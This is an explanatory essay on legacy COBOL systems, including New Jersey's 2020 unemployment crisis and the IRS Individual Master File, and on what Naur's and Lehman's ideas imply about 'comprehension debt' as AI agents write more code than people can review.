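# Legacy-code dependence as a precedent for software no living person understands

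## COBOL systems, the 2020 crisis and the question about AI-written code

COBOL (Common Business-Oriented Language) is a programming language for business records such as payrolls, bank accounts and benefit claims. American computer makers and government agencies specified it together in 1960. Banks and governments still run COBOL programs, mostly on mainframes, the large central computers that process such records in bulk. Programmers call these legacy systems, meaning old computer systems that stay in use because an institution depends on them and cannot easily replace them. Many of the people who wrote the programs have retired or died, and the institutions that still run them have found, sometimes during a crisis, that they don't fully understand them.

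AI systems now write most of the new code at some software companies, and banks have begun to use them too. A program that an AI system wrote last month could end up much like a COBOL program from 1975, in that it works and the institution relies on it, but nobody on the staff can fully explain it. It is an open question how far the experience with COBOL predicts what will happen with AI-written code, and the two cases differ in important ways.

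### A language meant for easy reading

In 1959 the US Department of Defense operated 225 computers, had 175 more on order, and had spent over $200 million on programs for them. A program for one manufacturer's machine generally would not run on another's. A survey that year put the average cost of programming at a data-processing installation at $800,000, and the cost of translating the programs for new hardware at $600,000. The Department agreed to sponsor a committee, later named CODASYL, to produce a common language. Its members wanted programs to run on different manufacturers' machines. They also wanted inexperienced programmers to be able to write them, so they used English words. In COBOL, `MOVE x TO y` copies the value of x to y, and the designers hoped that such statements would be clear without further explanation.

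They also thought of the language as a stopgap. One anonymous forecaster wrote in June 1960 that COBOL was unlikely to last the decade. But the Department pressed manufacturers to supply it, and it spread.

COBOL's English words helped less than its designers had hoped. Early versions made it hard to divide a large program into small, self-contained parts, and critics have long complained that the resulting programs are easy to read line by line but very hard to understand as a whole.

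Institutions kept these programs because they worked and were hard to replace. WHYY's *Why N.J. wants coders fluent in a 60-year-old language* quotes Kurt Rohloff, a computer scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, who thinks an "allergic reaction" to legacy systems is a little silly, since they work, the owner has already paid for them and the staff know how to use them. Size was one obstacle to replacement. The Social Security Administration still had more than 60 million lines of COBOL in 2018. A bank also cannot close its accounts for a month while it installs a new system, and replacement projects fail. Pennsylvania began replacing its COBOL unemployment system in 2006. By 2017 the project had cost $350 million, and the state was looking at new proposals. Replacement becomes harder still once the designers have left and the documents have gone missing, because nobody knows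 exactly what the new system would have to do.

Keeping old systems is also expensive. Banks spend up to 85% of their IT budgets on keeping decades-old systems running, according to PYMNTS's *2 Engineers, Unlimited Tokens and Cisco’s 98% Rewrite* (2026), though that figure is a maximum and doesn't show what a typical bank spends.

### New Jersey, April 2020

When the Covid-19 pandemic closed businesses in March 2020, Americans who had lost their jobs applied for unemployment insurance, which each state runs on its own computers. GovTech's *As Unemployment Claims Spike New Jersey Seeks COBOL Coders* reports that about 9,000 people in New Jersey filed claims in the week ending March 14, about 116,000 the next week and 206,000 the week after that. Applicants could not get through to the website, and callers jammed the phone lines. States also had to add the flat $600 a week that Congress had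 approved for claimants. On April 4, Governor Phil Murphy publicly asked for volunteers with COBOL skills, as well as health workers, and promised post-mortems on how the state had come to need COBOL programmers. Communications of the ACM's *COBOL Programmers are Back In Demand. Seriously* reported that many systems in other states could not keep up with the claims either.

How far COBOL was to blame is in dispute. During the emergency, New Jersey's governor and its technology office gave different accounts of what the state's system lacked. Chris Rein, the state's chief technology officer, said the challenge was more one of scaling up the computer infrastructure than of the language, and his office said it already employed people who knew COBOL. Experts who spoke to WHYY thought the original programmers might have designed the system for a limited number of claims a day, in which case someone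 would have to change the code. They also thought the machines might simply have lacked computing power. An outsider would have trouble telling these problems apart, because both produce a queue.

### What AI writes, and how it enters service

Source code is the text that programmers write, which other software turns into instructions a machine can carry out. A test is a small extra program that runs the code on a chosen input and compares the result with the right answer. A tester might enter a claimant who has already had the maximum number of weeks of benefits and check that the system refuses to pay. Tests cover only the cases that someone thought of. Changes to a working system usually also go through code review, in which a colleague reads the proposed change and approves it or sends it back. The team then merges the approved change, adding it to the shared copy of the code from which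 it builds the software it runs.

A coding agent is an AI system that takes a task from a person, then writes code, runs it, reads the error messages and makes corrections over many steps, with little human input. It can also write the tests, in which case code review may be the only step that requires a person to look at the code.

The companies that build these systems report that AI writes most of their new code. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said on April 22, 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code and that engineers approved it. The share had been 25% in October 2024 and 50% in the fall of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its Claude models had written over 80% of the code it merged in May. WireByte's *AI tools claim high percentage of code generation*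 (2026) gives roughly the same share for OpenAI.

These are firms' claims about themselves, and all three firms sell coding tools. Their definitions also differ, sometimes inside one firm. In January 2026, the head of Anthropic's coding product said that "pretty much 100%" of the company's code came from AI (Nolan, 2026). That spring, the company's chief financial officer said "90%-plus" (Thubron, *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written*). The speakers were probably counting different things, or not counting very carefully, so the figures don't show that the share fell from 100% to 80% in five months. Thubron points out that some companies report a share of new code, others of shipped code, and others of work in which AI merely assisted. The payments company Chime says that the AI-assisted share of the code it shipped rose from 29% to 84% in four months.

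Google's latest claim leaves out the share of code written by AI. The Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search* reports that Pichai, in remarks accompanying Alphabet's third-quarter results in October 2026, said teams in Chrome, Ads and Search had used the new Gemini 4 Argon model to ship 35% more code with 30% fewer errors.

Outside these companies, the reported shares of AI-written code are lower and vary widely. DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* reports an average of 51.9% in the second quarter of 2026 among the firm's clients, whose developers' work it measures. Yet most teams in the survey behind LeadDev's *Why AI isn’t writing most of your code (yet)* (2026) used AI for a quarter of their code or less, and large organisations were more cautious. Sonar, which sells code-checking software, surveyed 1,149 professionals, whose average estimate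 for 2025 was 42%, counting code that AI had "significantly assisted". EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) compares that survey with Google's claim and concludes that the industry-wide share remains unmeasured.

The best independent measurement of how much code is written with AI is already old. Researchers at the Complexity Science Hub in Vienna examined 30 million Python contributions on the code-sharing site GitHub and estimated that AI had a part in 29% of the American ones at the end of 2024, up from 5% in 2022. They used an AI model to identify the AI-written blocks, according to ITPro's *AI coding is taking off in the US*.

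Much less evidence is available about the kind of institution that owns COBOL systems. NatWest, a British bank, says its engineers generated 35% of its code with AI tools in 2025, according to Computer Weekly's *NatWest hails progress after £1.2bn spent on tech last year*. PYMNTS's *Goldman Benches Its Vibe Coders While BNY Lets Everyone Build* (2026) reports that Deutsche Bank has given coding assistants to more than 15,000 developers and holds each of them responsible for the code they submit. It also reports that Goldman Sachs first encouraged bankers and traders to build their own applications but has now restricted the tools largely to engineers and quantitative specialists. No government appears to have published the share of its code written with AI.

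Most of these percentages describe new code. An old institution adds only a little each year to what it already runs, so 35% of a bank's new code may be a small part of its whole system. A rule like Deutsche Bank's establishes who is responsible for a mistake, but a developer can be responsible for code that he does not understand.

### What a person may know about a program

Suppose that a state's benefit program contains this line:

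`IF WEEKS-PAID > 26 MOVE "N" TO PAY-FLAG.`

COBOL's designers made it easy to see what a line of code does, so a reader with no training can work out that the program stops paying a claimant after 26 weeks.

Learning how the whole system behaves takes much longer. Which other programs use `PAY-FLAG`? If a claimant finds a job and loses it again, does the count of weeks go back to zero? If another program updates the count only after this line has run, does the state pay a 27th week by mistake? To answer these questions, a programmer has to follow the data through many files, and may still miss something. In 2004, the old crew-scheduling system at the American airline Comair failed when it reached a limit that nobody in the company knew it had.

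A maintainer may also need to know why the code uses 26. The number may come from a statute, in which case only the legislature can change it, or a programmer may have picked it to get around a fault somewhere else. The line of code is identical in both cases, so the maintainer needs a document or a person who remembers the reason.

The same distinctions apply to AI-written code. In Verdict's *Is ‘nearly right’ AI generated code becoming an enterprise business risk?*, Roman Zednik of Tricentis says that tools can check syntax and basic security patterns, but that verifying how a change behaves inside a bank's connected systems is much harder. Tricentis sells testing software, so it has an interest in the matter. Zednik adds that AI often produces code that nobody specified and that makes no sense for the business. People looking for the reason behind such code may not find one, because no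 person ever had one.

"No living person understands this system" therefore describes one extreme of a scale, and most systems lie somewhere in the middle. An institution may have people who can read any line, two who can predict how the monthly payment run will behave, and nobody who knows the reason for half of the rules. New Jersey was in the middle in 2020, since it had employees who knew the language and kept the system going. Google is in the middle too. Its engineers approve the AI-written code, but they may study it for an hour or only glance at it first, and the 75% figure includes both cases. Some writers use the term "comprehension debt" for the gap between the code an institution runs and the code that someone there understands. This gap can grow large even while people there still understand some of the code.

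There is also a difference between software that nobody understands today and software that nobody could come to understand. Given enough months, a competent programmer can usually work out what old code does and much of how the system behaves. But the reasons it was written that way may be lost for good if nobody recorded them. So the phrase "no living person understands" is probably literally true most often of the reasons behind the code, and least often of what its individual lines do.

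### Three claims to test

The COBOL experience supports a prediction about AI-written code only if it supports something more definite than unease about old computers. One can put the precedent as three claims:

1. Systems outlive the understanding of them.
2. The institution's dependence on a system deepens in the meantime.
3. Audit and control weaken as a result.

COBOL, a stopgap from 1960, still runs in banks, which is decent evidence that systems last. With AI-written code, nobody may have understood the program in the first place, so the gap between the software in use and people's understanding of it could open in months rather than the decades it took with COBOL. The gap might never open if teams throw AI-written programs away and generate new ones every year, because the programs will not last long enough to become legacy code.

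A system becomes more expensive to leave with each year of use, as other programs, office procedures and staff habits come to depend on it. Pennsylvania's $350 million fits that account. If AI could rewrite legacy code cheaply, that would be evidence against it. PYMNTS reports that Cisco, the network equipment maker, aims to use AI to replace nearly all of its legacy code within two years, though this is still only a plan.

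The claim about audit and control is the hardest to establish because the words "as a result" assert a cause. Auditors check whether a system follows the rules, and control is the power of the people in charge to change what it does. Both might remain possible after people stop understanding the system. An auditor can compare each of a thousand payments with the law without reading any code. Control can also fail for other reasons. If New Jersey's technology officer was right, the state had people who knew COBOL but not enough computing capacity. Supporting the claim requires cases in which an institution could not check or change its own system because nobody understood it, and more money or a more powerful computer would not have helped.

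## How a program keeps running after the people who understood it have gone

A computer can run a program that nobody understands. It carries out the same instructions after the last person who could explain them has retired. People need to understand a program when they want to change it or when it does something unexpected, so an institution can lose that understanding and not notice for years.

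When programmers leave, the code and the manuals stay behind. In *Programming as Theory Building*, the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur (1985) argued that they take the most important part with them, which is their understanding of the program.

### What programmers know and documents leave out

Naur thought that the main product of programming was knowledge in the programmers' heads, and that the code and documents, which most people take to be the product, were secondary. He called this knowledge a theory, in a sense he took from the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle. For Ryle, someone who has a theory of an activity can do it well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. General principles are only part of such a theory. A student who can recite that force equals mass times acceleration has Newton's mechanics only if he can also see how the law applies to a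 pendulum and to a planet, and recognise new cases for himself.

A programmer who has the theory of a program can say what each part of the code handles in the world, where the program deals with any given thing, and why each part is the way it is. He can also respond sensibly to requests for changes. Suppose a legislature extends unemployment benefits to 39 weeks for people in retraining. A programmer with the theory might see that the program already treats seasonal workers in a similar way, and make the change there in a few lines. A programmer without it might add a separate set of instructions that repeats half of what the program already does.

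Naur did not think better documents could close this gap. To make the change well, the programmer has to notice that two situations in the world are alike, and nobody can write down complete criteria for that, any more than for the likeness between two faces or two tunes. Adding rules doesn't help, because applying any rule takes judgement, including a rule about how to apply other rules.

He supported the argument with two cases. In one, programmers in group A had written a successful compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, and group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different computer. Group B had the annotated code, full documentation, written discussions of the design and personal advice from group A. Even so, group A found that several of group B's major proposals ignored facilities that the compiler already had and that the documents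 discussed at length. Group A saw at once that these patches would have destroyed the design's power and simplicity, and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over group B's compiler without group A's guidance. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but shapeless additions had made it useless.

The other case was a system of about 200,000 lines for monitoring industrial production, which its maker adapted for each customer. The maker's fault-finding programmers had worked on it full time for several years, since it was being designed. They diagnosed faults from memory and the annotated code, and could not think of any further document that would help them. The programmers who ran the system at customers' sites had the documentation and full guidance from the maker, but they regularly had problems that the fault-finders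 solved easily.

These are anecdotes from Naur's own experience or from people he knew, and he measured nothing. The compiler case is the better evidence, because group B was motivated and had documents containing the information it missed. The fault-finding case is weaker because the fault-finders had years more practice than the customers' staff, so any account of expertise would predict that they did better.

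### Dead programs that still run

For Naur, a program is alive as long as a team that has its theory controls it and decides on all changes to it. The program dies when that team breaks up, though it may go on running and producing useful results. Its death becomes visible only when nobody can respond intelligently to a demand for change. To revive it, a new team has to rebuild the theory. To keep a program alive, newcomers have to work closely with people who already have the theory, much as a music student learns by playing under a teacher's guidance.

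People can usually still change a dead program, but not "intelligently". There are often many ways to make the same change that all produce the right output and pass the tests. Some fit the design and others are patches on top of it, but only someone with the theory can tell which is which. Programmers kept adding to the compiler for years after group A's guidance stopped, so a dead program can still go through a long series of changes that look successful. The harm appears later, because each patch makes the structure harder to follow.

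### How much change people can absorb

People can also stop understanding a program while they are still working on it. In *On Understanding Laws, Evolution, and Conservation in the Large-Program Life Cycle* (1979), the computer scientist Meir Lehman studied how large programs grew from one release to the next. In three systems, growth varied widely between releases, but the average over many releases stayed very steady. A release with high growth tended to precede one with little or none. Releases that grew by more than about twice the average had many faults, poor performance, delays and extra costs.

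Lehman called this regularity the conservation of familiarity. People who work with a program for some time come to know it so well that it hardly seems complex. A new release makes it unfamiliar again, even to those who helped write it, because each worked on only a small part. They have to understand how each change relates to the others and to the unchanged code. Ten changes form 45 pairs and twenty form 190, so doubling the number of changes roughly quadruples the pairs that might matter. Lehman therefore thought the effort of learning a release grew at least with the square of its content. Beyond some size, reading and testing are not enough, and people come to understand the program again only by operating the complete system.

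He also explained why the average settles down. Small releases go smoothly, which encourages managers to attempt larger ones, until one goes wrong and the next has to be a clean-up.

The evidence for this law is thinner than the word "law" suggests. Lehman admitted that he had no way to measure the content of a release, and he drew his curve of difficulty without numbers on its axes. The critic Derek Jones traces the early work to measurements of a single IBM operating system and thinks people would ignore such a dataset today. Most of the apparent exceptions to Lehman's laws in a survey by Herraiz (2013) are in open-source software. The exact constancy may well be an accident of the systems Lehman studied. The mechanism is more plausible, and it requires only that people learn at a limited speed. If a program changes faster than its maintainers can learn it, they will understand less of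 it each year even if none of them resigns.

### The Individual Master File

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) keeps individual taxpayers' accounts in the Individual Master File (IMF), a system that dates from the 1960s. Programmers wrote part of it in COBOL and part in assembly language, a notation very close to the machine's own operations. Its core programs post returns and payments to each account, calculate the balance and determine whether to send a refund or a notice. Auditors have followed the system for years, and their reports give an unusually detailed account of attrition, the loss of understanding when the people who have it leave.

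The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *IRS Needs to Take Additional Actions to Address Significant Risks* (2018) that 24 developers who worked on the Individual Master File, successors to its original authors, retired or moved to other positions between 2011 and 2017. The IRS had 32 available for the 2017 filing season, about four fewer than the work required. The agency's chief information officer said that training a new one took four to five years. The IRS had traditionally trained people from its own staff, who already knew how it processed taxes, but budget cuts had stopped this. In Naur's terms, the agency had interrupted the apprenticeship that keeps a program alive. On a related system, GAO counted ten functions that only one employee could support, which programmers would call a truck factor of one.

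**Successors patch the programs.** Congress keeps changing tax law, and developers have to update the code before the next filing season. By the time the programs were 30 years old, the IRS had made thousands of changes to the code and files, many for a single section of the tax code or a single office procedure. The IRS (2016) conceded in a reference guide that it could not easily or cheaply update its Master File for complex changes in law.

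Lehman's managers could follow a bad release with a small one. The IRS can't, because Congress sets much of the workload and the law applies whether or not 32 people can handle the work. The agency cut optional work instead. GAO reports that it cancelled planned improvements to the IMF, moved developers over from other projects and did less work on the IMF's replacement. Losing people who knew the old system therefore slowed the project meant to end the agency's dependence on them.

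**People forget what the old rules are for.** The evidence for this is less direct. The reason for at least one design choice has survived. Two separate programs do the core work, and an IRS document explains that they are separate because old limits on sequential processing meant a program could handle only one account at a time. Someone who didn't know this might think the division came from tax law and keep it indefinitely. It is hard to say how many features have lost their explanations. The IMF's risk logs list delays as a potential effect of staff lacking the institutional knowledge to resolve complex issues, but they don't record that any such delays occurred.

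The IRS tests its conversion of the IMF's core from assembly language to Java, a modern programming language, by comparing the new program's output with the old program's. The new program passes if the outputs match, according to *The Individual Tax Processing Engine Project Is Progressing, but Risks Remain* (2024), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS. When the outputs differ, the team may find a coding error in the Java or a problem in the logic or data of the IMF itself. It may also accept the difference if further tests show that it does no harm.

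Taxpayers' balances have to agree before and after the switch, so the comparison makes sense even for a program that its owners understand perfectly. Its use is therefore not evidence that nobody at the IRS knows the rules. But the method allows a team to reproduce a rule without learning what the rule is for, and to reproduce an old mistake along with it.

**The stable parts go unread.** In *Modernizing tax processing systems* (2022), Nancy Sieger, then the IRS's chief information officer, wrote that the conversion had to account for over 6,000 logical paths, or routes that a case can take through the code. The IRS uses some of them only once every ten years. A developer could complete five years of training without seeing one of these rarely used paths run, and would have little reason to read its code. Everyone who dealt with it last time may have retired before it runs again. This is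 an inference from Sieger's figures, and she doesn't report that it has happened.

The IMF kept working throughout these years. In the same audit in which it counted the lost developers, GAO found that the system had met all five of its performance targets, including those for refund errors, availability and on-time processing. A manager who watched only these figures would have seen no sign of trouble.

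The agency has since lost many more people. FedScoop's *IRS IT department has shrunk 42% under Trump* reports that 2,497 IRS IT staff left between January 2025 and January 2026, and that the agency moved another 1,143 to the chief operating officer's staff. These totals cover the whole department, so they don't show how many IMF developers were included. *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce* (Heckman, 2026) reports more than 4,000 hires across the agency in 2026. If training still takes four to five years, anyone hired that year to work on the IMF will be ready in 2030 or 2031.

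According to MeriTalk (2026), the IRS processed about 98% of the 177 million returns it received in the 2026 filing season, much the same as the year before. But updates to the systems that read paper returns were late because experienced IT purchasing staff had left. This shows that an agency can keep up its routine output while falling behind on changes. It isn't a case of a lost theory in Naur's sense, because the staff who left bought systems and did not program the Individual Master File.

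### Knowing the language and knowing the system

Reports about old government computers usually describe the problem as a shortage of people who know the language. Nextgov/FCW's *IRS is making headway on modernizing 1960s-era tax system, commissioner says* (2024), for example, notes that fewer and fewer programmers are proficient in assembly language and COBOL. That shortage is real. Sieger wrote that the IRS had only "a small cadre of experts" in assembly language, who had to update the old system while helping to replace it.

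The work can also depend on one person. Federal News Network's *2018 could be the year the IRS crosses the final frontier* describes Jian Wang, an IRS engineer who worked out, with a colleague, a method for translating the assembly code into Java. His temporary appointment was a week from expiring when the approval to keep him came through, and by then he had accepted another job. Federal News Network later reported that the IRS patented the method and had converted over 90% of the core code by July 2022. So a written method, perhaps with help from colleagues who stayed, was enough for the IRS to continue the translation without him.

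Sieger expected that "any trained developer" could update the system once it was converted to Java. That is true of the language, but doubtful for the other knowledge the work requires. IMF officials told GAO that their developers needed more than coding skills because they had to apply the tax rules that fit a given situation or tax year. A competent programmer can learn a new language in months, so if training takes four to five years, most of that time presumably goes into learning the tax system and how this program handles it. A Java programmer would still have to learn both.

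*GAO mainframe risk claims debunked*, published by the mainframe users' association SHARE, quotes a user who calls the supposed risk from old languages "nonsense", and it blames poor management instead. SHARE has an interest in defending mainframes, but it seems to be right about the languages. An employer can train people in COBOL or pay more for those who already know it, and New Jersey had such people in 2020. But an employer can't hire an outsider who already knows how the IMF treats an amended return from six years ago.

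Conversion may even make the second shortage worse for a while. The veterans know the assembly code well, but they will be unfamiliar with the Java version, which has some 200,000 lines and is, in Lehman's terms, one enormous release.

By 2022 the IRS had translated over 90% of the code, and it hoped to finish the rest in the 2023 fiscal year. It then had to show that the new program behaved like the old one, and the plan required 38 processing cycles without a defect before the two systems ran side by side. TIGTA reports that the project could not meet this condition in time, and that the chief information officer agreed to begin anyway, with the IMF kept ready as a fallback. The IRS later postponed the switch planned for January 2025, telling reporters that it was "important to take the time to get this transition right", according to Government Executive (2024). MeriTalk reported that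 in early 2025 the IRS paused all 23 of its active modernisation efforts to reconsider priorities. Money and politics explain some of the delay. But Naur had warned against assuming that editing a program's text is the main cost of changing it, and here the text was nearly finished years before anyone could rely on the new program.

### Whether a new team can revive a dead program

Old COBOL systems look like a counterexample to Naur's claim that rebuilding the theory of a program from its documentation alone is "strictly impossible". Many of them have run reliably for decades since their authors left, and their owners have kept changing them, for example to fix two-digit dates before the year 2000.

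Old programs that still run don't contradict Naur, because he accepts that a dead program can run. It is harder for him to explain how people still change them. In 2017 the IMF was about 50 years old, and its developers still updated it for each new filing season. But they had learned the system over several years in an agency where other people already knew it, which is how Naur says a theory survives. The audits don't show any time when everyone who knew the IMF had gone, so its long life isn't evidence that a new team can revive a dead program.

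A proper test would need a system that passed to strangers after everyone who knew it had left. Naur thought this would rarely happen, because an owner would be unlikely to give the job to a team with no knowledge of the theory. This makes his claim hard to refute and less important than it sounds.

The argument for the claim also has a gap. It shows at most that a document cannot contain a theory, which leaves open whether a reader can build one with the document's help. Physics students form the kind of judgement he describes partly by reading textbooks and working through problems, although no textbook lists every situation to which Newton's laws apply. New maintainers can also run the program on invented cases, read the tax statutes, and talk to the clerks who use the output. The strict claim doesn't rule this out, because it covers only revival "merely from the documentation", and almost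 every real attempt would use some of these other sources.

Naur calls revival "at best costly" and would rather have the new team solve the problem afresh. He also concedes that the revived theory may differ from the authors' theory and may not fit the code everywhere. Even then, the new team has built a theory, though it can't be sure that it has recovered the one the authors had.

How much it matters that the original programmers have gone depends on what the team wants to do. If the team wants to connect the code with today's tax law, its new theory of the program may be better than the old one, since the original programmers knew the law of the 1960s. If it wants to change the code, the theory only has to be accurate enough about the parts that the change affects, and the team can test that. But the reasons for the code may be lost permanently. If nobody recorded why a benefit program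 has a 26-week limit, no experiment on the program will reveal the reason. Without such reasons, the team may keep a workaround for a fault that someone repaired in 1983.

"Strictly impossible" is too strong, because the COBOL evidence suggests that successors can regain enough understanding to operate and change a system, slowly and at considerable cost, but often can't recover the reasons behind it.

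A system of this size can also be living in some parts and dead in others. Lehman held that no one person can grasp a large program, so its theory is divided among different people, and parts of it can be lost at different times. The IMF's developers probably have a good theory of the sections they rewrite every year for new tax law, while a code path that runs once in ten years may have been dead since the 1990s. If their chief asks whether they understand the system, they can honestly say yes, because they will be thinking of the parts they work on.

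## How AI-written code enters service without anyone understanding it

The IRS slowly lost its knowledge of the Individual Master File as the people who had it retired, but with AI-written code, an institution may never have that knowledge in the first place. A developer asks a coding agent for a feature, the agent writes it, the tests pass, and a colleague approves the change after a quick look. Everyone has done roughly what the job requires, yet the institution now depends on code that nobody there has understood.

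### Several meanings of comprehension debt

Programmers were comparing AI-written code with legacy code before they had settled on a name for the problem. In July 2025 the programmer Steve Krouse published "Vibe code is legacy code". Vibe coding means accepting what an AI system writes without studying it. In an extract on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, Krouse recommends it for prototypes, because code becomes legacy code only if someone has to maintain it. Someone who doesn't understand the code can only ask the AI to fix it, which Krouse compares to paying off one credit card with another.

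Jason Gorman, of the training firm Codemanship, wrote about "comprehension debt" that September. According to a blog post that quotes him, *comprehension debt* (2025), the debt arises when teams produce code faster than they can understand it. Willison (2025) quoted an October complaint that used a similar term, "cognitive debt", for careless AI-assisted work that exhausts the colleagues who have to review it.

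In February 2026, the computer scientist Margaret-Anne Storey expanded on the term "cognitive debt", which she uses for a team's loss of shared understanding. She described an entrepreneurship course she had taught, in which student teams built software products. After seven or eight weeks, one team could no longer make simple changes without breaking something. The students blamed messy code, but when Storey went through it with them, none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts should work together. Student projects also broke down at this stage before AI, so the story is useful as an illustration of cognitive debt but weaker as evidence that AI causes it.

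*From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) describes three kinds of debt in software. Technical debt consists of shortcuts and poor structure that make the code hard to change. Cognitive debt is in people's understanding of the system. Intent debt is in the records, and it grows when nobody writes down the goals, limits and reasons behind a system. Old government systems such as the IRS's Master File usually have all three.

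*The Hidden Costs of Coding With Generative AI* (Anderson, Parker and Tan, 2025) classes the undocumented COBOL in banks as technical debt and warns that careless use of AI will add more. Storey's division is more useful here, because one kind of debt can fall while another rises. A coding agent can reduce technical debt by tidying a program and writing tests for it, while the team understands less of the program each month. A bank's AI-written code could be as hard for the staff to understand as its COBOL, even if it is much cleaner.

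In *Comprehension Debt* (March 2026), the software engineer Addy Osmani defined the debt as the gap between how much code a system contains and how much of it any person understands. His main worry was code review, which used to teach people about the system. A senior engineer could once read code faster than a junior one could write it, but with AI the junior engineer can produce code faster than the senior one can check it.

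These definitions give different answers about the same system. Suppose a benefits office runs 100,000 lines of code, its staff understand 40,000 of them, and it adds no code this year. Osmani would count a debt of 60,000 lines. On a literal reading of Gorman's sentence, the office isn't taking on any debt, because it isn't producing code. If only one employee understands those 40,000 lines, Osmani's figure stays the same, but Storey would worry, because she treats dependence on one or two people as a sign of cognitive debt.

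*Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) compares the understanding a team has with the understanding its work requires. By this definition, the debt may be close to nothing if the 60,000 lines calculate a benefit that the legislature abolished years ago. This is the most sensible definition in principle, but the hardest to apply, because nobody knows in advance which code will need attention. Comair's staff had no reason to study the limit in their crew-scheduling system until the system reached it. Osmani's definition is cruder, but it works for code of any age, so it suits a comparison with COBOL.

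Writers also disagree about whether teams know they are in debt. Osmani thinks the debt usually builds up without anyone deciding to take it on, through hundreds of reviews in which the code looked fine and more changes were waiting. But *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) describes developers who knowingly put off understanding generated code because it worked. One of them described the method as "You first let it run, and if it works, you keep moving forward." A team that knows about its debt can at least set aside time to study the code.

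It is unclear how common any of this is. Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed 76 blog posts, articles and discussions by practitioners, and many such accounts respond to Storey's original post. The review is good evidence of what programmers worry about, but Tavantzis and colleagues didn't try to estimate how often these things happen.

### Code that never had a theory

In *Epistemological Debt*, the software executive Frank Ginac (2026) distinguishes several ways maintainers can come to lack a theory, in Naur's sense, of their own system. One is attrition, the kind of loss Naur described. Another is non-construction, in which nobody forms a theory because the person who would have worked out the code hands that job to an AI system. A third is divergence, in which a maintainer has a good theory of an older version, but the code has since changed without her working out the changes.

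Ginac illustrates divergence with an engineer who built the part of a payment service that retries failed payments. Retrying is risky because the first attempt may have gone through after all. The service therefore gives each payment a unique key, and her code refuses to charge twice for the same key. Three years later, AI-generated changes rework the retry code over six months. She reviews and approves each one, and every test passes. Then customers start to see duplicate charges. She goes straight to her check, which was the right place to look in the system she built, and finds it working as she designed it. But one of the changes has moved the step that creates the key, so each retry now arrives with a new key and looks like a new payment.

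Ginac invented this case and says it isn't evidence. A tired engineer might have approved the same change without seeing the problem. He suggests testing for this by reminding the engineer to check carefully. If she then finds the fault, she had only been inattentive. For non-construction, he can cite an experiment in which people who learned a programming library with AI help understood it less well than those who learned without it, but he has no comparable evidence for divergence.

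An engineer's theory of the code can also go out of date without AI. A human colleague could have moved the key, and Lehman's programmers lost familiarity with their own systems at every large release. But a person who changes code forms a new theory of it. The engineer could have asked whoever last worked on the retry code, and that colleague would probably have remembered the change, whereas there may be nobody to ask when an agent wrote it.

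AI-written code differs from COBOL mainly in that it can enter service without anyone ever having understood it. The programmers who wrote the Master File understood it, so their successors could learn from people who knew the system. Ginac argues that AI tools remove this opportunity, because newcomers never form a theory of the program and the veterans who might have taught them are losing touch with the code at the same time. Naur preferred to have a new team solve the problem afresh when a program died, but this remedy also stops working. An agent can now rewrite the program very cheaply, but the team learns little from watching.

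Ginac probably draws the contrast too sharply. A developer who describes a feature in detail, argues with the agent about the design and reads the result has formed some theory of the code, even if she typed none of it. Storey and Tavantzis et al. both point out that programmers pasted code they didn't understand from websites long before AI. Storey thinks the difference now is that the gap can grow faster and is harder to notice.

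### The arithmetic of unread code

A line that a person writes by hand comes with at least one person who has thought about it. A line that an agent writes needs a reader, and reading takes time. One can estimate how much unread code a team will have after t weeks:

**backlog after t weeks = starting backlog + t × (lines merged per week − people × reading hours per week × lines read per hour)**

A team of 8 people who each spend 10 hours a week reading code, at 200 lines an hour, can read 8 × 10 × 200 = 16,000 lines a week. If the team merges 20,000 lines a week, its backlog of unread code grows by 4,000 lines a week, or 208,000 lines a year.

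These inputs are illustrative, so the result of 208,000 lines a year is not a forecast for any real team. The reading rate is the least certain input, because a programmer can skim the layout of a web page much faster than she can follow a tax calculation. If the team read 250 lines an hour, the backlog would not grow. At 100 lines an hour, it would grow by 624,000 lines a year.

The formula is more useful for showing what happens when output rises. The team could close its original gap if everyone read for 12.5 hours a week instead of 10. If output doubles to 40,000 lines a week and everyone still reads for 10 hours, the backlog grows by 24,000 lines a week, six times as fast as before. To keep up, each person would have to read for 25 hours a week, which leaves little time for anything else.

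In some respects the formula overstates how much of the code the team understands. It counts a line as permanently understood once someone has read it, but readers misunderstand and forget code, and an agent may rewrite the line next month. If one of the 8 resigns, the team can read 2,000 fewer lines a week, and everything that only she understood goes back into the backlog. On the other hand, teams delete code, and much of what they keep is so routine that nobody needs to read every line.

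The team may also notice no effect for a long time. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) suggests that the time saved in writing the code may just have to be spent later, when someone needs to understand it to correct or extend it.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told his engineers in June 2025 to double their productivity with AI within a year. His measure was merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change that a developer submits for review. The study used records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

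The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The median size of a change rose from 35 lines to 61. By the end, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. The total number of pull requests had grown by a factor of 3.1 but the number of reviewers by only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

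The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. Human reviewers also wrote comments on fewer pull requests, down from about 39% to 21%, while the share they approved without commenting stayed at about half.

People reviewed more than twice as many pull requests in April 2026 as in early 2025, but output grew faster. If the 89% applied in early 2025, people reviewed about 89 of every 100 pull requests at that time. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 by April 2026, and people reviewed about 211 of them. The number that no colleague reviewed therefore rose from about 11 to about 99.

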